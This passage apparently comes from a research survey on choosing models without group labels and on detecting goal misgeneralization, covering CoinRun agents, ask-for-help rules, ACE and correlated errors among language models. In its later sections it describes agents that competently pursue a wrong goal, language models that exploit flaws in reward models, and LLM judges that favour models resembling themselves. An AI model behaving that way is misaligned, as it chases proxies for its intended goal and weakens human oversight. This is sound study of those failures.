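Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information*, propose a measure of what the missing group labels cost. Let $\Gamma$ be the training settings that someone tries, $f_\gamma$ the model that results from setting $\gamma$, and $\mathrm{WGA}$ its worst-group accuracy on test data. The price of unawareness is

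$$\mathrm{PoU}=\frac{\max_{\gamma\in\Gamma}\mathrm{WGA}(f_\gamma)}{\mathrm{WGA}(f_{\gamma^*})},\qquad \gamma^*=\arg\max_{\gamma\in\Gamma}\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{val}}(f_\gamma),$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{val}}$ is average accuracy on the validation set. A price of 1 means that choosing by average accuracy found the best model available. A price of 2 means that the best model was twice as accurate on its worst group as the chosen one.

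| Method | Waterbirds: chosen model's worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds: price | CelebA: chosen model's worst-group accuracy | CelebA: price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 44.9% | 1.03 | 34.8% | 1.01 |
| Learning from Failure | 51.1% | 1.32 | 40.0% | 1.68 |
| Just Train Twice | 44.5% | 1.36 | 37.8% | 1.25 |
| MaskTune | 35.7% | 1.53 | 37.0% | 1.07 |

MaskTune hides the parts of the training images that a model relied on most and then continues training. The highest penalty in the study was 5.26, for Learning from Failure on coloured digits, where the chosen model classified 3% of its worst group correctly.

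A low price doesn't mean a good model. Standard training had a low price on CelebA because the chosen setting was close to the best available, but even the best got only about 35% of the worst group right. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also discard settings with a worst-group accuracy of zero to keep the ratio finite, so the measure leaves out the worst failures. In the noisy-label example, source accuracy picks a model that follows colour and has a worst-group accuracy of 0%, so the price would be infinite. The measure may also overstate the benefit of group labels, because its numerator uses test data to find the best model, which a small validation set with group labels might miss.

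They give two reasons why average accuracy misleads. First, a validation set drawn like the training data contains the same shortcut, so models that use the shortcut score well on it. Second, relying on average accuracy can end training too early. On Waterbirds, while the network was improving on birds whose background conflicted with their type, its accuracy on the other birds fell for a while before recovering. Because those other birds are the large majority, the average fell too, and a rule that stops training when validation accuracy drops would have stopped it then.

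They also weighted the Waterbirds validation images to match the training proportions, because even average accuracy on the standard set reveals group information. If Arefin and colleagues used the standard set without such weights, this may explain why their concept method reached 90.6% on Waterbirds whether they used true groups or average accuracy to decide when to stop training.

Their own method adds no settings to choose, so its price is 1 by definition. It records the loss of every training image at every pass, splits each class into two clusters by these loss histories, and repeats images from the smaller cluster until the two are equal in size. Worst-group accuracy was 55.9% on Waterbirds and 40.0% on CelebA, better than standard training but still low.

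### Inferring the groups

If nobody has labelled the groups, the errors of a shortcut model can help to find them. Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, use them to choose among versions of a single network. Their procedure needs class labels but no group labels:

1. Train a network in the standard way and freeze everything except its last layer.
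2. Divide a held-out labelled set at random into a retraining half and a selection half.
3. Split the selection half into two sets on which the network's mistakes differ as much as possible, then split each set by class. With two classes, this gives four inferred groups.
4. From each class in the retraining half, take the $k$ examples with the highest loss and the $k$ with the lowest, and train a new last layer on them. Repeat this for several values of $k$ and several strengths of regularisation.
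5. Keep the version with the highest accuracy on its worst inferred group.

The split in step 3 uses an earlier method called environment inference. For two classes, write $z$ for the network's logit and $y$ for the label (+1 or −1), and imagine multiplying the logit by a number $w$. At $w=1$, the loss on the example changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dw}\log\!\big(1+e^{-w\,y z}\big)\Big|_{w=1}=-\frac{y z}{1+e^{y z}}.$$

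The method assigns examples to the two sets so that the average rate in each is as far from zero as possible. The rate is positive for every wrong prediction and negative for every correct one, so a complete search would separate the wrong predictions from the correct ones.

The procedure works only if the standard network has learned the shortcut. When the standard network is the colour model of the noisy-label example, its errors are exactly the cases where colour conflicts with the label. The inferred groups then match the true ones, and the rule picks the shape model. But if the standard network were the shape model, the inferred groups would separate the cases where shape conflicts with the label. The shape model would score 0% on its worst group and the colour model 90%, so the rule would pick the colour model.

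In practice the search takes 20,000 small steps, and examples that the network gets right with high confidence have rates close to zero. These examples probably stay near their starting assignment, so the two sets do not cleanly separate errors from correct predictions. Ghaznavi and colleagues compared this split with others and found the mixture useful. The table gives worst-group accuracy for the chosen version, averaged over three runs. UrbanCars images show cars against city or country backgrounds with a second object beside them, and both the background and the object are shortcuts.

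| How the selection half is split | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| True group labels | 89.4% | 84.6% | 83.5% |
| Environment inference | 88.4% | 85.3% | 82.1% |
| Errors of the standard network | 82.1% | 48.4% | 79.2% |
| Errors of a random last layer | 88.7% | 78.1% | 82.4% |
| (Standard training, no selection) | 66.4% | 47.4% | 18.7% |

On CelebA, splitting by the standard network's errors was hardly better than standard training. Ghaznavi and colleagues attribute this to mislabelled or poor-quality images. A network gets these wrong whether or not it uses a shortcut, so selecting for accuracy on them can favour the wrong model.

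Inferred groups don't have to be very accurate. In the noisy-label example, suppose colour conflicts with the label in a share $\pi$ of an inferred group, and the split is otherwise unrelated to shape. The colour model is right on $1-\pi$ of the group and the shape model on 75%, so the shape model is more accurate there if $\pi$ is above 25%. Conflicts make up 10% of all source cases, so they only have to be more than two and a half times as common in one inferred group as they are overall.

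Still, this near-parity with true labels is unlikely to hold in general. All the candidates here share the same frozen features, and the worst settings scored only about 10 to 25 points below the best on the validation data. Choosing among unrelated networks is harder. Ghaznavi and colleagues used their inferred groups to tune another method, which retrains the last layer with more weight on examples the standard network found difficult. Its worst-group accuracy was 82.6% on Waterbirds and 72.5% on CelebA, compared with 90.4% and 82.0% with true groups. The balanced backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation set also help the procedure, so the CelebA result is more convincing.

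Group inference fails if the attribute that defines the groups doesn't predict the label. Ghaznavi and colleagues describe MultiNLI and CivilComments as having imbalanced data, not spurious correlations. On these datasets, the share of minority examples differed between the two inferred sets by only 1 to 2 percentage points in the reported classes, compared with 17 points for one class and 51 for the other on Waterbirds. Ghaznavi and colleagues therefore report no results for inferred groups on the two text datasets.

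Selecting a model by inferred groups can also work better than selecting by true groups if the true groups are incomplete. Ghaznavi and colleagues joined photographs of animals and vehicles to small pictures with two shortcuts, style and colour, and labelled groups only by style. When colour matched the class label 95% of the time, selecting by style groups gave a worst-group accuracy of 48.5%, and selecting by inferred groups gave 51.2%. The gap is small, but retraining the last layer on data balanced by style gave only 42.7%.

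Another way to recover groups is to cluster explanations of the model's predictions. Spectral relevance analysis, which the reproducibility study tested, makes a heat map of the pixels that influenced each prediction and groups similar maps. A person then decides whether each cluster represents a shortcut and labels all its images at once. In that study, the method worked poorly with complex features and with severe imbalance. It would be most useful in these conditions, since a shortcut obvious in a heat map is easier to find by other means.

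### Signals that need no group labels

Kumar's perturbation test, published in August 2026, detects affected training examples instead of ranking models. It blurs each image heavily and flags those for which the network's prediction changes. On Waterbirds, it flagged 70.4% of the images whose background conflicted with the bird, compared with 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Only 169 of the 462 flagged images (36.6%) had conflicting backgrounds.

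Kumar then split each class into flagged and unflagged images and retrained the network with equal weight on the four resulting groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the groups came from true labels. The false alarms did little harm because they only gave extra weight to images that the network could already classify. The procedure uses class labels from the source data but no group labels, even to choose settings. But the evidence comes from one run on one dataset, and Kumar did not compare the procedure with other ways of inferring groups or test other amounts of blur.

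The flagged images could serve as an inferred group for ranking candidates, and a precision of 36.6% would be enough in the noisy-label example. But the test may not work on held-out images, because the network hasn't memorised them. Counting how often each candidate's predictions change would be a poor substitute because, like neighbourhood invariance, it could favour a model that follows the background.

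The flip-risk score of Achara and colleagues, published in April 2026, is the entropy of a segmentation network's choice between two animals. It is computed on target images without labels of any kind. Like Kumar's test, it detects affected examples. Averaging it over a dataset to compare networks would have the same weakness as ranking them by entropy.

### A few target labels

Labels for a handful of target examples can be more useful than any of these signals, because they give a direct estimate of target accuracy. Among the ten clean-label candidates, mean agreement ranks the one core model below all nine shortcut models. The shortcut misleads in 90% of target cases, so one random target label puts the core model first 90% of the time, and two labels do so 99% of the time. In the noisy-label example, five random target labels put the shape model ahead of the colour model about 98% of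 the time.

Such small numbers are enough only because the gaps in accuracy are so large. Suppose two models for a two-class problem disagree on some target examples, and the better one is right in a share $s$ of those disagreements. If someone labels $m$ of them at random and picks the model that is right more often, the chance of not picking the better model is at most

$$e^{-2m(s-1/2)^2}.$$

If the models differ by 5 points in accuracy and disagree on 15% of the examples, the better one is right on two thirds of the disagreements. Labelling 54 disagreements brings the chance of choosing the worse model below 5%. Labelling examples at random would take about 360 labels to include 54 disagreements.

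Labels can't help select a good model if none of the candidates is good. If all ten clean-label candidates were shortcut models, there would be no disagreements to label, and labeling a few random target examples could show only that every candidate was mostly wrong.

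## Do confidence and agreement reveal a misgeneralized goal?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, rewarding what it achieves instead of giving it a label for each input. An agent can learn a shortcut this way too, which then affects what it pursues. A misgeneralized goal is one that earned reward in training but differs from the intended goal, and that the agent pursues competently in new situations. Such an agent looks skilled while it does the wrong thing, so its actions may give an observer no more warning than a shortcut model's predictions do.

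### A coin that always lies at the right-hand end

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. The best known uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 only for reaching a coin. In all 100,000 training levels, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The levels differed in other ways, so the agent had to learn to run and jump in general. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

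They then trained a series of agents and varied how often the coin was in a random place. Random coins in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and more of them reduced it further. By comparison, standard training on Waterbirds still produces shortcut models even though 5% of the images conflict with the shortcut. A little randomness wasn't enough in every game, either. In a maze where the agent had to find cheese, the researchers placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner, and the agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

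Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and checked whether the agent was trying to get the coin. When they made the coin invisible, the agent's average reward hardly changed, so it had probably been hitting the coin by accident on its way to the wall. Training with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough to produce an agent that found coins anywhere.

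These tests show that the agent isn't pursuing the coin, but not what it is pursuing. Its behaviour fits both "move right" and "go to the wall". Langosco and colleagues distinguished the two by making the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going through it every time, which fits "move right".

### How far the comparison with classifiers goes

In CoinRun, the coin is the core feature and its position is the shortcut. The training levels are the source data, and the levels with moved coins are the target data. Shah and colleagues also describe known image shortcuts as misgeneralized goals. A network that classifies skin lesions as malignant when there is a ruler in the picture can be described as detecting rulers. Their definition requires that the model could do the intended task in the new setting, or could learn it quickly, and that its behaviour there fits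 a different task. The network doesn't need to represent a goal internally.

The comparison weakens because an agent's action changes what it sees next, while a classifier's prediction has no effect on the next image. An agent that runs past the coin spends the rest of the level in places where there is no coin ahead of it. Shah and colleagues built a gridworld (a simple game on a square grid) in which the agent's own success causes the shift. The agent collects apples, as well as shields that protect it against monsters. Agents trained on episodes of 25 steps almost always had monsters around them. When the only change was to lengthen episodes to 200 steps, trained agents often destroyed all the monsters, and the agent trained on short episodes then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples.

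The other difference is that an agent's confidence applies to its next action, while its goal shows only over many steps. At most points in a CoinRun level, an agent heading for the wall and an agent heading for a coin further along should both move right. The agent heading for the wall can be confident that it should jump over a monster, and be correct. Its mistake is to keep going past the coin, and nothing in its training made that a difficult decision.

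An agent's predictions of its own reward may also look like evidence that it learned the intended goal. The training method that Langosco and colleagues used also trains a critic, a network that predicts how much reward the agent will get from its current position. They compared the critic's predictions on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The predictions were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. Selecting agents by predicted reward would therefore favour this one for reaching the wall at the end of a level, even with no coin there.

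Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test of whether behaviour is directed at a goal. It compares two explanations of a path through an environment, one in which an agent heads for some target and one in which a "device" follows a fixed rule from observation to action. They tried the test on paths they generated themselves in a gridworld.

| Path | Probability that an agent produced it |
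|---|---|
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 0.9999 |
| Goes to where the goal used to be | 0.9999 |
| Moves mostly at random after a change of starting point | 0.0674 |

The test distinguishes a model that has lost its skill from one that pursues the wrong goal, but it gives the second model the same score as one that pursues the right goal. Their definition of goal misgeneralization therefore also requires low reward in the new environment, which someone without labels or rewards from that environment can't measure.

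Agreement can also fail to reveal a misgeneralized goal. Langosco and colleagues found the same wrong behaviour across several training runs with different random seeds. Agents trained this way would therefore agree on where to go, but their agreement may reflect a shared shortcut and, unlike disagreement, puts no lower limit on their errors. Disagreement over single actions may reflect style rather than different goals, because two agents with the same goal can jump at different times.

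### Asking for help when uncertain

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of whether an agent's uncertainty reveals a wrong goal. They trained one agent on CoinRun levels with the coin at the end, and an expert agent on levels with the coin in random places. They then ran the first agent on 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. At each step, a rule determined whether the agent was uncertain enough to ask the expert for help. If it was, the expert's action replaced its own for that step.

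They tried five measures of uncertainty: the highest probability the agent gives to any action, the highest logit, the probability of the action it chose, the logit of that action, and the entropy of its action probabilities. They set the thresholds using the training levels. For example, the agent might ask for help whenever its highest probability was lower than in 80% of the training steps. This needs no reward information from the new levels, much like setting a classifier's threshold on source data.

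All five rules did better than no help, even when the agent asked very rarely, and they did not differ significantly from one another. Action uncertainty therefore helped, but the agent mostly asked at the far right wall, where the coin had been in training, and rarely when it came across the coin in the middle of the level. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent became uncertain because the coin was missing and the level didn't end. The uncertainty was a sign that something was wrong, but it came after the mistake. That may be good enough for someone deciding whether to use the agent again, but it's much less useful if the mistake can't be undone.

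When the threshold was set so that the agent asked the expert for help on 20% of training steps, the agent also asked on close to 20% of steps in the new levels, and the same held for other percentages. The agent's overall uncertainty had hardly changed, although it was now missing coins. This suggests that average thresholded confidence, applied to the agent's steps, would have estimated almost no loss of performance. The evidence is indirect because the expert's help also changed which situations the agent met.

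Trinh and colleagues also tried an anomaly detector, a separate network that learns what observations from the training levels look like and flags observations that are far from them. It barely did better than the five uncertainty rules when its input was the game image. It did clearly better with the agent's hidden features, but its requests did not follow the appearance of the coin.

An agent that asked the expert for help at random, with a fixed probability at every step, did significantly better than all five uncertainty rules and about as well as the anomaly detectors. The gain over no help therefore came from the expert's actions, not from using uncertainty to decide when to ask. Random requests probably worked better than the uncertainty rules because they are spread over the whole level, so some come before the agent has passed the coin.

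To find out how much better a rule could be, they trained two rules directly on the new levels, which nobody could do in real use. Both did far better than every other method, and better than the expert playing alone. The rule given the game image asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The rule given only the agent's hidden features asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. This second rule had learned a shortcut and tended to ask near ledges, because many of the coins in its training levels lay there.

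Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's hidden features don't represent the coin. If so, no score computed from the agent's confidence or features could respond directly to the coin, whatever the threshold. An agent that kept some information about the coin, as Kina and Petersen's X-ray network did about the disease, might ask for help at better moments.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, supports part of this picture. It compared 23 methods for deciding when an agent should hand control to an expert, in 19 environments that include grid mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. No method was best in more than three environments, and asking the expert at random beat more sophisticated methods in several. Among rules trained with access to the test conditions, those that saw the raw observations did better in 15 of the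 19 environments than those that saw only the agent's internal signals. Contrary to the CoinRun study, rules based on action probabilities clearly beat the anomaly detector in 10 of the 19.

However, this benchmark tests mainly whether agents know the limits of their skill. Its version of CoinRun changes the difficulty of the levels but doesn't move the coin to expose a wrong goal. Danesh and colleagues' method for choosing among help rules would also be hard to apply to a wrong goal. They can't test the rules on the new tasks in advance, so they simulate the situation on the training tasks, with the original agent as the expert and a less trained copy as the agent that needs help. This worked well in most of their environments. But if the original agent has learned to run to the wall, the simulated expert does too, and in the training levels it still finds the coin there. The simulation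 would then favour asking for help when the copy lacks skill, but not when the goal is wrong. The method also requires a rough estimate of how well the agent does on the new tasks, which would be enough to expose a wrong goal.

Newer robot studies use signals other than action confidence to decide when a robot needs help. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained a robot's help requests on records of earlier interventions, including how helpful they had been and how much progress the robot made alone. The learned rule reduced unnecessary alerts and made exploration more efficient, but it depends on someone having recorded whether the help was useful. In *EqC* (2026), a garment-folding robot gives up control when an alarm based on "energy consistency" goes off. In a proof of concept, a control script written by GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model,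 then took over. Astra had prepared the script by analysing the same 18 demonstrations that trained the robot and then practising on the real robot. If those demonstrations had left the goal ambiguous, the robot and the script could have ended up with the same wrong goal. Both studies deal with robots that get stuck or fail at a task, so they don't show whether these signals would detect a robot that succeeds at the wrong task.

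### Finding the goals that fit and testing between them

If the agent's own uncertainty is a poor guide, an alternative is to look for several goals that explain the training rewards equally well and then find out which is right. This applies the idea behind sets of classifiers trained to disagree to reward functions. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) did this in *CoinRun* with an algorithm called ACE. Their agent first trained on the usual levels, then explored 50 levels with moved coins and recorded the first 50 steps of each, without receiving any reward. ACE compared these recordings with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate reward functions. One was high when the agent reached the right-hand end, and the other when it reached the coin.

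The researchers used the candidates in two ways. They showed a person one typical high-scoring image for each candidate, and the person picked the coin. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on the new levels, using the chosen candidate as its reward. The other version, "prudent" ACE, received no answer from a person and maximised the average of the two candidates. They tested each agent on 50,000 new levels:

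| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple rule that always goes right | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE, no human answer | 65.42% |
| ACE with one human answer | 71.70% |

The simple rule shows that almost all of the standard agent's 59% comes from running into coins on the way, though the score could be mistaken for partial success. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the remaining 3.6 points to the agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. In one level, the standard agent stood jumping against the right wall with the coin visible behind it, whereas the ACE agent went back for the coin.

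One answer from a person therefore improved results by about 6 points over the prudent version and 12.6 points over the standard agent. As with two classifiers that disagree, a single label is very informative once someone has found a case that separates the candidates. The prudent version has no close counterpart among classifiers, because an agent can sometimes make progress towards two goals in the same level, but a classifier that sees a gull in a forest has to give one label.

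The evidence is narrow, though. It comes from one game, ACE is proprietary, and the agent with the human answer still missed the coin in 28% of levels. ACE produced exactly two candidate goals, one of which was right. In a task with many possible proxies, the right goal might not be among the candidates. Even in CoinRun, the actor's "move right" and the critic's "go to the wall" differ, and only a permeable wall distinguished them.

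Other tests directly examine how behaviour changes when the situation does. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention in a way that observers can check without knowing the agent's goal. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if it would change its behaviour once that outcome was guaranteed anyway. They apply this definition to the earlier CoinRun results. When the coin lies directly in front of the standard agent, it still carries on to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not its reason for going there. An agent trained with coins in varied places stops travelling to the end in that situation, which shows that it had been going there to get the coin.

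Ward and colleagues also applied the test to the language model GPT-4. When they instructed it to make the user say "banana", it dropped hints until the user said the word, and then stopped. If the user said "apple" instead, it kept hinting. The result was less clear when GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive. When the researchers added that the user already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused to translate them. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn the recipe. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may instead have revealed what the text was about. Changing a situation to test a model's goal can also change what the model knows about it.

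Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested goals on a much larger scale. They trained agents in mazes to reach either one object of a given colour and shape or two in succession. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, over 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs. For 108 agents, they fitted a single score to each object, and these scores predicted the more frequent choice in held-out pairs 89.73% of the time. The agents mostly chose consistently between unfamiliar objects, although nothing in training required them to. Unfamiliarity alone therefore doesn't make behaviour erratic, and an observer who waits for erratic behaviour may miss a wrong goal.

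Brown and Young's agents generalised more by shape than by colour. Langosco and colleagues found the opposite in a maze experiment, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The two studies used different objects and training, so there may be no general rule about which feature an agent will follow. Brown and Young also found that an agent still valued features of its first goal after training on a second one. An evaluation of only the latest stage of training could therefore miss a goal left over from an earlier stage.

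Some policies can be read directly. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains agents whose policy is a decision tree. In one gridworld, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The tree solved that layout, but reading it made clear that it did not express the general task of avoiding lava and reaching the goal. The researchers confirmed this by moving the goal and the lava. Reading a tree doesn't require a confidence score or a second agent, but it is practical only for policies small enough to read.

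All these tests rely on situations in which the candidate goals lead to different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) states this requirement explicitly. Its method concentrates training on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of what was achievable. The method doesn't require knowing the wrong goal in advance, but it assumes that training can include levels that tell the goals apart and that the reward is reliable there. Where no such levels are available before deployment, the paper suggests that other approaches may be necessary, such as the ask-for-help study. That study found that the agent's own signals came late, so the case with no distinguishing levels remains the hardest.

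### Agreement among language models and reward models

Shah and colleagues suggest keeping a collection of models that all fit the training data and deferring to a person wherever the models disagree. They note that this can be too cautious if it requires unanimous agreement, and that otherwise it depends heavily on the prior probability given to each model. More basically, the collection must include a model with the right goal. Several CoinRun agents trained with the coin at the end of the level would all run past it when it is moved, so they would not disagree and the person would not be consulted.

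The same idea appears in the training of language models. Developers often train a language model to get high scores from a reward model, which learns to score answers from human comparisons. If the reward model has a flaw, training exploits it. Averaging several reward models, or taking the lowest of their scores, should help as long as their flaws differ. Eisenstein and colleagues tested such ensembles in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). Reward models that did about equally well on familiar data gave very different scores once training had changed the language model's answers. Ensembles reduced the exploitation, and they worked better if the members came from separate pretraining runs than if they differed only in the final stage of training. But some flaws remained because every member had them. Shared pretrained weights caused the same problem for agreement-on-the-line.

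Pretraining models separately doesn't guarantee that they'll make different errors either. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared over 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of benchmark questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed.

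Correlated errors can make two models agree more often while making their agreed answers less reliable. As an invented example, suppose each model gets 20% of four-option questions wrong. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, the models agree on about 65% of questions, and the agreed answer is right 98% of the time. If instead both are wrong on 15% of the questions and give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, they agree on 84% of questions, but the agreed answer is right only 89% of the time.

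Goel and colleagues studied how this affects oversight in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also from 2025. They measured how much two models' mistakes overlap after adjusting for the models' accuracy. Language models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were more similar to their own, and mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. These studies predate the current generation of models, so they can't show how similar the newest models' mistakes are.

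These studies measured errors in answers and scores, mostly on questions with a known right answer. We can only infer that models with correlated errors would also share a wrong goal. The inference is plausible when both have the same cause, which is training data that fit two interpretations. Shah and colleagues give a small example with Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model. They showed it ten worked examples in which it had to ask the user for the values of two unknowns before evaluating an expression. When they then gave it an expression with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. The examples fitted both "ask for what is missing" and "ask at least one question first". A second model given the same ten examples could easily have settled on the same reading, and its agreement with Gopher would then have been no evidence that the question was needed.
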